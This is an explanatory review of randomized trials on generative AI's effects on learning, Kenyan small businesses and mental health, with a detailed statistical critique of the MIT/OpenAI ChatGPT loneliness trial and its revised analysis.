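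Later trials have mostly found gains or no clear effect. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports the result that differs most from the Turkish one. Undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without ordinary AI tools, then took tests without AI immediately afterwards and a week later. Those who had used AI scored higher on the first test and kept a smaller lead on the second. The lead lasted among students who used AI as a tutor but faded among those who had it write for them. This fits the crutch explanation, but the students chose how to use the AI, so those who used it as a tutor may already have been more eager to learn.

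Tools designed for teaching have done fairly well. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a British classroom trial, tested LearnLM, a Google model built for education, under the supervision of human tutors. LearnLM helped pupils correct their mistakes as well as human tutors did alone, and its pupils did better on the topics that followed. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) gave students a delayed test and found marginally significant gains when AI help was part of a system that required three correct answers in a row. OpenAI's *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* describes a randomized study of ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students towards an answer. Students offered it scored higher in neuroscience than the control group, but the difference could have been due to chance.

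*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used a large set of logs from ALEKS, a commercial mathematics platform, and concluded that generative AI had reduced both the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they gained. The logs record ordinary use of the platform, without random assignment, so they are weaker evidence of cause than the trials. But they cover students using whatever AI they like without supervision, which the trials of teaching tools leave out.

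### Business advice in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, from poultry farms to internet cafés, recruited through advertisements that did not mention AI. The researchers gave 322 of them, chosen at random, free access to a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp. It was instructed to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions suited to an owner with little money.

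The other 318 received links to business training guides, which served as a placebo. Earlier research had found that owners rarely use such guides, and only one person in the trial mentioned them when describing changes to their business. Sending the guides gave the control group some contact and encouragement, so any difference between the groups was less likely to be due to the mere experience of receiving help.

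The study ran from May to November 2023. Owners reported their profits and revenues in three surveys before the launch and four in the roughly two months after it. Since 97% completed every survey, attrition is not a serious concern. The researchers combined the figures into one index, measured in standard deviations, and capped extreme values so that a few very successful businesses would not dominate the results. The estimated average effect of access to the adviser was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.16. With a stricter cap, the estimate was −0.01.

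The adviser's effect differed between stronger and weaker businesses. Among owners whose performance had been below the median before the launch, those with the adviser did about 8% worse than the control group, while among owners above the median they did about 15% better. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10% for weak performers and says only that strong performers may have gained over 15%.

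### Testing a split

Two separate results, one for each half of the sample, are not enough to show that a tool affects the halves differently. One estimate can pass a significance test and the other fail it although the true effects are the same. Researchers therefore estimate the difference directly. A simplified version of the calculation is

$$Y = a + bA + cS + d(A \times S)$$

where *Y* is the performance index after the launch, *A* is 1 for owners with access to the adviser and 0 for the others, and *S* is 1 for owners who were above the median beforehand and 0 for those below it. For a weak performer, access changes the index by *b*. For a strong performer it changes the index by *b* + *d*. The number to test is *d*, the difference between the two effects.

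Some of the weak performers had had a bad few months and would have recovered without help, but this does not distort the result because the control group included such people too.

In the Kenyan data, *d* was 0.27 standard deviations in the 2024 paper and just over 0.20 in the published one. If the adviser had affected both halves equally, a difference at least that large would have appeared by chance about one time in a hundred (p = 0.01).

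That figure means much less if researchers choose the split after seeing the results. Suppose the adviser affected every owner equally, and a researcher divided the owners in twenty unrelated ways, such as by age, trade or town. Each split would have a 5% chance of passing the usual test by luck, so the chance of at least one passing would be $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. If the researcher reported only that split, it would look like a real finding.

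Otis and colleagues registered their plan on 21 August 2023, about two weeks before the typical owner answered the first survey after the launch. They planned three splits of the owners, by earlier performance, gender and previous use of ChatGPT. To correct for making three tests, they multiplied the smallest p-value by three and the next by 1.5, and left the largest unchanged. The p-value for earlier performance rose from 0.01 to 0.03, and there was no clear difference by gender (p = 0.36) or previous ChatGPT use (p = 0.52).

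The split probably reflects a real difference, but this is one trial with a moderately strong result. The evidence that weak performers lost is stronger than the evidence that strong performers gained, which had a corrected p-value of 0.09. The results were also weaker when the researchers analysed profits and revenues on a roughly logarithmic scale. They argue, reasonably, that this scale exaggerates small differences among businesses earning almost nothing.

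### Good advice and bad choices

Otis and colleagues had planned to compare strong and weak performers, but they developed their explanation for the difference afterward. In a February 2024 draft, they attributed the weak performers' results to harder questions. In later versions, they reported no meaningful difference in what the two groups asked or in the advice they received. A statistical model used to distinguish strong performers from weak ones by their questions was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing.

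Instead, they now argue that strong performers chose better from the suggestions. Some of these owners described specific changes, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café or finding another source of power during blackouts. About 53% of weak performers with the adviser reported discounts or advertising, compared with 41% of those in the control group. Cutting prices loses money if sales don't rise enough to make up for it.

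This explanation is plausible, but some of the same data fit it poorly. Among strong performers in the control group, 55% also mentioned discounts or advertising, so the adviser raised weak performers to about the same rate as successful owners who didn't have it. Discounts may suit a strong business better than a weak one, but the trial did not test that. Also, half of the weak performers who used the adviser sent it nine messages or fewer, which is little contact to explain a fall of nearly 10% in profits and revenues.

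A newer model might produce a different result. The 2023 adviser had no up-to-date information and could use only what owners typed, whereas a current assistant can search for local prices or go through a set of accounts. If the weak owners' problem was choosing between good and bad suggestions, better suggestions should help them most.

Later evidence on who benefits is divided, perhaps because the jobs differ. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a trial at the Chinese company Alibaba, which randomly gave some customer-service staff an AI assistant. On average, those staff worked faster and got higher customer ratings, and the weakest staff gained most. There were also signs of larger gains among newer developers at Microsoft. Replying to a customer is a narrower task than running a shop, so there is less room to pick the wrong suggestion.

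*Mapping AI into Production* reports a trial of 515 fast-growing startups in which researchers showed some firms how others had reorganized their work around AI. Those firms found 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the control group. As in Kenya, the gains were largest at the top, in this case at or above the 90th percentile, but the startups got examples rather than an adviser. Because the percentiles rank firms by their final results, the pattern does not prove that the firms that started strongest gained most.

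Two more trials will test the Kenyan result more closely. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) is a registered year-long trial with entrepreneurs that was due to finish in November 2026. *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (Bhattacharya, Roessler and Tibanywana, 2026) is an ongoing trial in Tanzania that compares the effects of a spoken AI adviser, digital training, both together and neither.

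### Therabot and the waiting list

In March 2025, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues at Dartmouth College published *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) calls it the first clinical trial of a therapy chatbot based on generative AI. The team used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. It randomly assigned them to use Therabot, a smartphone chatbot built for mental health treatment, or to join a waiting list. Treatment lasted four weeks, and the team measured symptoms again at eight weeks.

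Symptoms of depression, anxiety and disordered eating fell more among participants who used Therabot than among those on a waiting list, according to *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025). Therabot users said they could trust and communicate with it about as well as with a mental health professional, but the trial did not compare its results with a therapist's.

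Dartmouth's account wrongly gives the number of participants as 106, which is presumably only the half that received Therabot. It also wrongly describes some participants as diagnosed with an eating disorder. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, a review, explains that this group was at high risk but had no established disorder, so for them the trial is evidence about prevention more than treatment.

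A waiting list shows how similar people change before they get the treatment. People tend to volunteer for a trial when they feel particularly bad, and many would feel better a month later anyway. Seasons, news events and filling in the same questionnaires also affect both groups alike. If scores on a depression scale fall by 6 points with the chatbot and by 2 on the waiting list, researchers without a control group would attribute all 6 points to the chatbot, even though people would have improved by 2 without it.

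The other 4 points are the effect of getting the chatbot instead of being told to wait, which includes more than the therapy. People with a new treatment expect to improve, and they receive daily prompts and regular attention. People on a waiting list may be disappointed, or may put off seeking other help because they know their turn is coming, which would make the chatbot look better than it is. Participants also know which group they are in, which can affect how they describe their symptoms.

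In the week-long loneliness experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, daily questionnaires alone seemed to help as much as the chats. If the comparison group had been on a waiting list with no daily contact, the chatbot might have appeared to work.

One remedy is to give the control group some other activity, as researchers later did in loneliness trials with games, journals and human conversation. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, a 2017 trial of an earlier therapy chatbot called Woebot, partly did this by giving the control group written information. Over two weeks, depression fell more among Woebot's users. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, puts that difference at about 0.44 standard deviations and reports no significant difference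 in anxiety. But Woebot's users liked it better than the control group liked its reading material, so their expectations may have differed too. Across the review's 14 studies, depression fell in the short term and the results for anxiety were mixed.

The Therabot trial is good evidence that offering this chatbot for a few weeks helps more than offering nothing, which is useful to know where people face long waits for care. It provides little evidence about general-purpose chatbots. These have improved greatly since the trial, but more fluent conversation does not make a chatbot a better treatment. Heinz and colleagues also pointed out that nobody had trained or evaluated existing companion chatbots to treat clinical symptoms.

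In the pilot trial *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. Comparing the two chatbots separates the effect of the therapeutic design from the effect of having something to talk to. But with about 62 people per group, a trial will more often than not miss a difference smaller than about a third of a standard deviation, so showing that the two chatbots work equally well would take a much larger trial.

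## The four-week ChatGPT trial by MIT and OpenAI

People talk about their feelings with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which had more than 400 million weekly users by February 2025. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, ran a randomized trial in which 981 adults used it for four weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) gives further details and adds a study of ChatGPT's ordinary use.

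On average, participants finished the month slightly less lonely and slightly less sociable. Those who used ChatGPT more finished worse on all four measures than those who used it less. Neither result establishes ChatGPT's effect on people, because every participant had a chatbot and chose how long to talk to it. Researchers randomly assigned only whether participants typed or spoke and what kind of topic they discussed, and these made small differences. The figures below are the ones reported in the news in March, before Fang and colleagues revised their analysis in October 2025.

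### Three versions of ChatGPT, three kinds of conversation

After a pilot with about 100 people, the researchers registered their questions in advance and recruited people through CloudResearch, which finds paid participants for online studies. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the four weeks and received $100 each. The high dropout rate weakens all the comparisons below. All the participants were in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary the two teams wrote together.

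The participants were 40 years old on average, more than half were married or in a relationship, and about half worked full time. Nearly half already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week, but 70% had never used its voice mode and 72% had never tried a companion chatbot such as Replika. The trial therefore provides little evidence about teenagers, whom it excluded, or about people who seek out an AI companion.

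Each participant received a special ChatGPT account running GPT-4o, a model that could both write and speak. Chance assigned the account to one of three versions:

- Text was the ordinary ChatGPT with its advanced voice mode switched off.
- Neutral voice had an added instruction to be "formal, composed, and efficient" and to keep emotions in check.
- Engaging voice had an added instruction to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and to reflect the user's emotions.

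Participants were also randomly assigned to one of three kinds of conversation. In the open condition, they talked about whatever they liked. In the personal condition, they received a new prompt every day, such as a request for help reflecting on what they were most grateful for. In the non-personal condition, the daily prompts covered topics such as budgeting or the history of technology. Combining the three versions with the three kinds of conversation produced nine conditions, with about 109 people in each.

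The researchers asked all participants to have a conversation of at least five minutes with ChatGPT every day for 28 days, and let them use the account as much as they wanted beyond that. Participants reported their mood after each daily conversation and answered weekly questions about their emotional state and their feelings towards ChatGPT. They also completed longer questionnaires at the start and end of the study.

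Two features of this design make it harder to compare text with voice. Participants with a voice account could still type, and they counted as having completed the study if they held ten spoken conversations in the month. Some of the "voice" participants may therefore have typed on most days, which would make the difference between the groups look smaller than it was. The wording of the replies also differed between versions. Phang and colleagues used software to look for signs of emotion in the conversations and found them more often in the text version's replies than in those of either voice, even the engaging one. Any difference in how voice and text users fared could therefore be due to the voice or the wording.

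### Four scores

Fang and colleagues measured four outcomes with existing questionnaires. Each participant's score is the average of their answers to several questions. The last column of the table gives the average score at the first measurement and the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around that average.

| Score | What one of the questions is about | Range | First measurement |
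|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | How often the person lacks companionship | 1 to 4 | 2.22 (0.77) |
| Socializing | How many relatives the person sees or hears from at least once a month | 0 to 5 | 3.23 (0.92) |
| Emotional dependence | Distress at being separated from the chatbot | 1 to 5 | 1.45 (0.73) |
| Problematic use | Loss of control over using the chatbot | 1 to 5 | 1.20 (0.35) |

The socializing questionnaire measures how many people participants are in contact with, not how much time they spend with them. A participant who still hears from the same six relatives and friends, but half as often, can get the same score as before. The questionnaire is therefore an imprecise way to find out whether time with a chatbot replaces time with other people.

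The two scores about the chatbot have a different weakness. Fang and colleagues first measured them at the end of week one, after everyone had been using the account for seven days. Any dependence that developed in that week is part of the starting score, so the trial could not detect it as a change. Both averages were also close to the bottom of the scale, so most participants showed hardly any sign of either problem.

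All four scores are self-reported. Participants who are embarrassed about needing a chatbot may deny it on a questionnaire, and answering questions about loneliness for four weeks may change how participants think about it.

### Five minutes a day

The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for five minutes a day. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes, or about two and a half hours over the whole month, and average use barely changed from week to week. The lightest user averaged 1.01 minutes a day and the heaviest 27.65. Most people were near the bottom of that range, and a few were far above the rest.

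The assigned mode and type of conversation both affected how long people spent with ChatGPT. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, neutral-voice users 5.56 and engaging-voice users 6.16. Participants who could choose their topics averaged 6.02 minutes, compared with 5.12 for those given personal prompts and 4.92 for those given non-personal ones. Because participants were randomly assigned, these differences are better evidence of cause than findings based on how long participants chose to talk.

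The gap between text and voice may be partly an artefact of the measurement, though. The researchers couldn't directly measure the length of typed conversations as they could spoken ones, so they estimated both by the same rule. If a message came within a minute of the one before, they counted the whole interval, and if it took longer, they counted 15 seconds. A participant who spent three minutes composing a question was therefore credited with only 15 seconds. Phang and colleagues checked the rule against the true length of the spoken conversations and found that it tended to underestimate, and they warn that it may do so especially for text. The text group's estimated average of 4.35 minutes therefore doesn't prove that its members fell short of the required five.

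Most participants seem to have done only the task they were paid for, so the trial mainly tested five minutes a day of assigned conversation. Even the heaviest user spent less than half an hour a day. Phang and colleagues list the assigned use as a limitation, since most emotional use of a chatbot is presumably voluntary, and people who have to discuss a set topic with a voice they didn't choose may not come to like the chatbot. They also doubt that 28 days is long enough for well-being to change measurably.

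Participants who went far beyond the minimum give some idea of voluntary use. The heaviest tenth of users were most often in the condition with the engaging voice and no set topic. Among participants who could choose their topics, those who used ChatGPT more devoted a larger share of their conversations to small talk.

### The results of March 2025

Loneliness and socializing both fell by about 0.02 points a week, or roughly 0.08 points over the four weeks. Both falls were statistically significant (p < 0.0001) but tiny, at about a tenth of a standard deviation. The loneliness score averages eight answers, so moving one answer by one step changes it by 0.125. The average score would fall by 0.08 if about two in three participants gave a one-step less lonely answer to a single question and no other answers changed. The socializing score averages six answers, so the same fall would require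 a one-step change from about half the participants.

The table shows the other main results. Each number is the difference in final score between people with the same starting score. All but the one marked were statistically significant by the usual standard.

| | Neutral voice instead of text | Engaging voice instead of text | Personal instead of open topics | One standard deviation more daily use |
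|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Chance | Chance | Chance | The participant |
| Loneliness | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socializing | No clear difference | +0.03 (not significant) | No clear difference | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

The last column shows the result that became famous. Heavier users ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent than lighter users who had started with the same scores, and their use was more problematic. The difference in loneliness was 0.03 points, equivalent to one participant in four giving a lonelier answer to one of the eight questions. If the relationship is linear, someone whose daily use was three standard deviations above average would finish about 0.09 points lonelier than an average user, on a scale from 1 to 4.

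Of the four scores, loneliness had the weakest link with use. The difference was about 4% of a standard deviation of the starting scores for loneliness, 5% for socializing, 11% for problematic use and 14% for emotional dependence. When Phang and colleagues divided the participants into ten groups by total use, they described a trend for the other three scores but did not mention one for loneliness. How lonely people were at the start mattered far more than how long they talked. Someone who began the month one point lonelier than another participant ended it about 0.88 points lonelier.

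The first three columns are closer to what the trial was designed to test. Both voices did better than text on three of the four scores. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness than open ones, but less dependence and less problematic use. All these differences are small too, and the largest, 0.11 points of dependence, equals about one answer in nine moving by one step.

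Some of these differences could easily be due to chance. The trial compared two voices with text and two kinds of prompt with open conversation, on four scores each, which makes 16 tests. Under a strict correction like the one Otis and colleagues used in Kenya, a difference would need a p-value below about 0.003 to count as significant. None of the differences in loneliness meets that threshold (p = 0.005, 0.02 and 0.02), but the differences in dependence and problematic use between each voice and text do.

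They still don't isolate the effect of the voice, because Fang and colleagues compared people with the same daily minutes of use, and the assignment had itself changed the minutes. Suppose an engaging voice keeps reluctant people talking for six minutes, while only keen people type for that long. A comparison of six-minute speakers with six-minute typists would then compare reluctant people with keen ones, which randomization is supposed to prevent.

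The advantage of voice also shrank as daily use rose. Relative to text users, people with the neutral voice socialized less (−0.05 points) and showed more problematic use (+0.03) for each standard deviation increase in daily use. When the topics were non-personal, heavy use was associated with a smaller drop in socializing but a larger rise in dependence. The joint summary describes voice as better with brief use and worse with prolonged daily use. That may be true, but nobody was assigned to brief or prolonged use, so the finding depends on how much participants chose to use the chatbot.

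OpenAI reports that the engaging voice, which was warm and expressive, led to no worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text, though one might expect it to make people more dependent. This is reasonable evidence against a large harm at the small amounts of use in this trial.

### Everyone had a chatbot

Fang and colleagues call the text version and the open conversations their "control" conditions. These work as controls for questions about voice and topic, but people in both conditions used ChatGPT every day. No group went without a chatbot, so the trial provides no estimate of how participants' loneliness would have changed without one.

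A tenth group that only filled in the questionnaires would have provided that estimate, as the waiting-list group did in the Therabot trial. If loneliness in that group had stayed level, the 0.08-point fall in the other nine would have been attributable to ChatGPT. If it had fallen by 0.15 points, ChatGPT would have reduced an improvement that was going to happen anyway. The published data fit both possibilities equally well.

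Fang and colleagues point this out and mention holidays and the seasons as other possible causes. For example, people could be in touch with fewer relatives at the end of a month that began around a family holiday. The study's questionnaires may also have had an effect, as they may have in the week-long loneliness experiment by De Freitas and colleagues.

Average loneliness and socializing both fell during the trial, but without a group that didn't use AI, it can't show that ChatGPT caused either change. It therefore can't establish whether people found company in ChatGPT, felt less lonely and stopped making an effort to see their friends, which is the displacement that the short lab experiments could not test. The socializing score also wouldn't have picked up a modest loss of time with friends. Phang and colleagues say they would add a group without AI if they ran the study again, and researchers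 included such groups in later trials.

### Why heavier users did worse

Participants chose how long they used ChatGPT, so even a comparison group without a chatbot would not have explained the results for heavy users. ChatGPT may have made them lonelier, or people whose month was going badly may have used it more. Someone who lost a job in the second week, for example, would have had more free time, fewer colleagues to talk to and a new problem to discuss. Fang and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and scores at the start of the study, but those adjustments can't correct for later events.

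Phang and colleagues use socializing to show how complicated these relationships are. People who began with less social contact used ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), and people who used it more tended to lose contact over the month (−0.22). Yet people who began with less contact tended to gain some. That gain is probably regression to the mean, since people who score unusually low once are likely to score closer to their normal level the next time, whether or not they use a chatbot.

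Regression to the mean doesn't explain the heavy users' losses, however. They started somewhat lower than the others, so it should have raised their scores, but their scores fell. Something else, whether the chatbot or events in people's lives, linked use with a loss of contact. The correlation was weak, at −0.22, which means that differences in use account for about 5% of the variation in how people's socializing changed.

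The same caution applies to the personal traits that Fang and colleagues explored. Participants who became attached to others easily tended to end up lonelier, and those who trusted the chatbot more tended to end up more dependent on it. These patterns suggest whom to study next, but the researchers did not randomly assign trust, attachment or minutes of use.

Researchers could test the effects of heavy use directly by randomly assigning usage limits, for instance by capping some accounts at five minutes a day and leaving others unlimited. They would still have to trust participants not to switch to another chatbot after reaching the cap.

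### Millions of ordinary conversations

In the companion study, OpenAI's researchers analysed over 3 million real ChatGPT conversations. They wrote 25 classifiers, each a question about a conversation for a language model to answer, such as whether the user is seeking emotional support or whether the chatbot is using a pet name. No person read the conversations. The classifiers produced about 36 million answers, presumably the source of the "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions" in OpenAI's summary and many news stories.

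The study focused on people who talked to ChatGPT aloud. It compared heavy users, who had been among the top 1,000 users of the advanced voice mode on at least one day, with a random sample of people who used that mode. A pop-up survey in November 2024 received 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from heavy users. The two groups gave similar answers. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did. Because people chose whether to respond, those with strong feelings about ChatGPT may be overrepresented.

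The conversations showed a much sharper divide among users. Among about 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English, most rarely set off a typical classifier for signs of emotion, often in fewer than 1% of their conversations. In the top tenth, these signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. Some of this may come from the method, because a long conversation offers more chances for a false alarm. When Phang and colleagues corrected for length in the trial's conversations, the heaviest users' scores fell somewhat, but the overall pattern remained.

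A trial of ordinary volunteers can reveal little about people who rely heavily on ChatGPT for emotional support. If one user in a thousand did so, we would expect a trial with 981 participants to include about one of them, and any harm to that person would barely change the average. Among 400 million weekly users, the same share would be 400,000 people. Researchers can find them in the traffic data and see what they do when nobody has paid them or told them what to discuss.

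Comparing the two studies, Phang and colleagues also conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. In a preliminary sample of ordinary traffic, most of the classifiers flagged voice conversations 3 to 10 times as often as typed ones. The trial, which assigned people to voice or text at random, found no clear sign that speaking made conversations more emotional. Its set topics and short sessions could have hidden a real effect, but the authors' explanation is more likely.

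Phang and colleagues followed the heavy users for up to three months. For most, the emotional content of their conversations changed little, though it increased for a small group and decreased for another. This is weak evidence against the idea that heavy users typically become dependent. Users entered the group on a day of exceptionally high use, so their later behaviour was likely to look calmer. The usage data also don't show events such as a bereavement or a new relationship, or how lonely users felt after closing the app.

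### How the results were reported

Fortune (2025) wrote that ChatGPT "might be making its most loyal users lonelier". Engadget's *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT* said that higher use "translates to higher loneliness". Gizmodo wrote that chatbots "can make people lonely", but added in the same sentence that the people who felt more alone after heavy use had mostly felt alone beforehand. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* concluded from the same two papers that ChatGPT "may ease loneliness", which is nearly the opposite.

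The first three reports said that time spent using ChatGPT affected loneliness, though the trial only found a link between the two. The fourth credited ChatGPT with the average fall in loneliness, but the trial had no comparison group of people who didn't use ChatGPT, so it couldn't show this.

The researchers had warned against this on the day of publication. In their joint summary, they advise "against generalizing the results", describe the link between extended daily use and worse outcomes as a correlation, and add that self-reports may not capture what people really feel. But the Media Lab's website hosts an article titled *OpenAI says ChatGPT might be making its most frequent users more lonely*, which goes further than OpenAI did.

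Journalists could also find causal language in the trial paper, where the section reporting the result is headed "Daily AI chatbot usage impacts loneliness and socialization with real people". The abstract correctly says that higher use "correlated with" loneliness, but doesn't mention that the trial had no group without a chatbot.

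## How dropouts and a revised analysis changed the ChatGPT result

In March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that people who spoke to ChatGPT ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent on it than people who typed for the same number of minutes a day. The version released in October, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), does not include that finding. It reports that no version of the chatbot or kind of conversation had a detectable, statistically significant effect. Participants who used the chatbot more still did worse, but they had chosen how much to use it.

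Both analyses use the same 981 people, 39% of the 2,539 who enrolled. With so many people missing, differences as small as the March ones could easily result from which participants stayed.

### March and October side by side

| | March 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtitle | A Longitudinal Randomized Controlled Study | A Longitudinal Controlled Study |
| Voice compared with text | Less loneliness and dependence, with an advantage that shrank as use rose | No significant effect |
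| Assigned topics | Personal topics: slightly more loneliness, less dependence. Non-personal topics: more dependence among heavy users | No significant effect |
| More use, by choice | Worse on all four scores | Consistently worse outcomes |
| Personal traits | Attachment to others went with loneliness, trust in the chatbot with dependence | Trust in the chatbot and social attraction to it went with dependence and problematic use |

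The revised paper's subtitle no longer includes the word "randomized", although the new abstract still describes a randomized experiment. The study did assign voices and topics at random, but its main positive finding now comes from the part of the study that participants controlled.

Fang and colleagues give no reason for the change, either in the new abstract or on the Media Lab's page for the paper. The March text is still easy to find online, and journalists still use it. In an article about a 2026 study of lonely students, the news site 404 Media wrote that some chatbot use had "initially appeared beneficial in mitigating loneliness". The March abstract used those words when comparing voice with text. Without that comparison, they suggest that using ChatGPT made people less lonely than not using it, which neither version could test.

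The October result doesn't show that the voices had no effect. A rough calculation from the March figures shows how large an effect the trial could have missed. About 327 people used each version of ChatGPT. Loneliness scores had a standard deviation of 0.77 points at the start, and each extra point at the start went with 0.88 points at the end. If scores were as spread out at the end as at the start, that leaves a standard deviation of about 0.37 points that starting scores don't explain. The standard error of the difference between two versions is then

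$$0.37 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{327} + \frac{1}{327}} \approx 0.029$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends nearly 0.06 points either way. If voice really lowered loneliness by 0.04 points, as the March paper had it, a trial of this size would miss the effect about seven times in ten. It would need a true difference of about 0.08 points to have a good (80%) chance of finding one. The October result is therefore compatible with no effect and with the effects of March, but it makes a large difference between voice and text unlikely, at least among people who finished.

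### Five records for each person

The appendix of the March paper analyzed the effects of voice in two ways. A mixed-effects model, which accounts for several answers coming from the same person, showed no significant effect of either voice, but an ordinary regression did show significant effects.

The regression table lists 4,896 degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of independent observations minus the number of quantities the model estimates. In a trial of 981 people, it should be below 981. Instead it is close to 4,905, which is five times 981, so the regression apparently treated each participant's five weekly records as if they came from five different people.

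Asking 200 people one question gives much more information than asking 40 people the same question five times, because the repeated answers will mostly agree. A regression that ignores this makes the standard errors too small. With five records per person, the correct standard error is larger by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{1 + 4\rho}$$

where ρ is the correlation between records from the same person. If ρ is 0.8, the factor is 2.05. If the five records are identical, it is 2.24.

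The published numbers fit this explanation. In March, the largest difference in loneliness between a voice mode and text was 0.04 points with a p-value of 0.005, which implies a standard error of about 0.014. The rough calculation above gave a standard error of 0.029, about twice as large. With that figure, the p-value would be around 0.17, and the difference would not be statistically significant.

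The link between daily use and loneliness is better supported than the effect of voice. It is estimated from all 981 participants, while a comparison of two versions of ChatGPT uses only two thirds of them, split into two groups. The standard error for the link should be about 0.37 divided by the square root of 981, or 0.012. The reported 0.03 points for each standard deviation of use is then about two and a half standard errors, with a p-value near 0.01. So if the March regression did count people five times, fixing that alone would remove the effect of voice on loneliness and leave the effect of use, as in the October results. This is a reconstruction, and Fang and colleagues have not said that they made this correction.

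### Why equal minutes mislead

The March comparison had another weakness, which a larger trial would not have fixed. It compared people with equal minutes of use so that longer conversations would not explain a difference between voice and text. But minutes of use are a post-treatment variable, meaning they were measured after randomization and the treatment may have changed them. It probably did, since people with voice accounts talked for longer than people who typed.

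To see what can go wrong, suppose that half the people in each group are prone to dependence and end the month with a dependence score of 2.0, whichever version they use and however long they talk. Everyone else ends with 1.2. The voice's only effect is to make conversations longer.

| | Minutes a day by text | Minutes a day by voice | Dependence at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prone to dependence | 6 | 8 | 2.0 |
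| Everyone else | 3 | 6 | 1.2 |

The average dependence score is 1.6 for both typists and speakers, so a plain comparison correctly shows that voice makes no difference. Among people who chat for 6 minutes, however, all the typists are prone to dependence and none of the speakers are. These typists score 2.0 and the speakers 1.2, so comparing only them makes voice seem to reduce dependence by 0.8 points.

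Randomization had put equal numbers of dependence-prone people in the two groups. Matching participants on minutes of use undid that balance, because in this example 6 minutes is a long time for someone typing and a short time for someone speaking.

The same mistake is harder to see in a regression. A regression fitted to the four kinds of people in the table, with voice and daily minutes as predictors, estimates that voice lowers dependence by 0.77 points and that each extra minute a day raises it by 0.31, although both true effects are zero. These estimates match the two main claims made in March, that voice protects people and that heavy use harms them. The example doesn't prove that the real findings arose this way, but a trial in which the chatbot affected nobody could have produced both.

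It's possible to estimate roughly how much the adjustment mattered in the real trial. In a simple linear regression, the difference between two groups without the adjustment equals the adjusted difference plus the extra use multiplied by the coefficient for use. People with the engaging voice spent 1.81 minutes a day longer than typists. Suppose the standard deviation of daily use was 4 minutes, so that this is about 0.45 standard deviations. The adjusted difference in dependence was −0.11 points, and each standard deviation of use went with 0.10 points more, so the plain difference would be

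$$-0.11 + 0.45 \times 0.10 \approx -0.065$$

or about three fifths of the adjusted one. For loneliness, the same calculation turns −0.03 into less than −0.02. The March regression also let the effect of voice vary with use, so these figures are approximate. But the direction is clear: the adjustment made voice look better than a plain comparison would have.

Adjusting for loneliness at the start of the trial, by contrast, makes the estimate more precise without unbalancing the groups. Participants answered the loneliness questions before they had used their accounts, so the voice cannot have changed their answers.

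The "initial" scores for dependence and problematic use don't have this advantage, because they date from the end of the first week. If the engaging voice raised dependence in that week and the rise then wore off, the voice would look protective, because its users' scores would fall while text users' scores stayed level. This weakness affects the paper's strongest results for voice in March, which were on dependence and problematic use.

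A designer might reasonably want to know whether a minute of speaking affects people differently from a minute of typing. But to answer that from this trial, researchers would have to assume that nothing unmeasured affects both how long people chat and how they feel at the end, which is hard to believe about a month of ordinary life.

### The 1,558 people who are missing

The trial lost 1,558 people between enrolment and the final analysis. Some stopped taking part, and Fang and colleagues excluded others for missing days, sending too few messages or answering surveys late.

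Those exclusions go beyond ordinary attrition. A participant who gets bored with ChatGPT after ten days can still answer the last questionnaire, as can someone who returns it late, and an intention-to-treat analysis would count their answers. By excluding such people, the researchers measured how a version of ChatGPT affects people who keep to the schedule, rather than everyone who receives it. Butler and colleagues did something similar at Microsoft when they removed engineers who had ignored their instructions.

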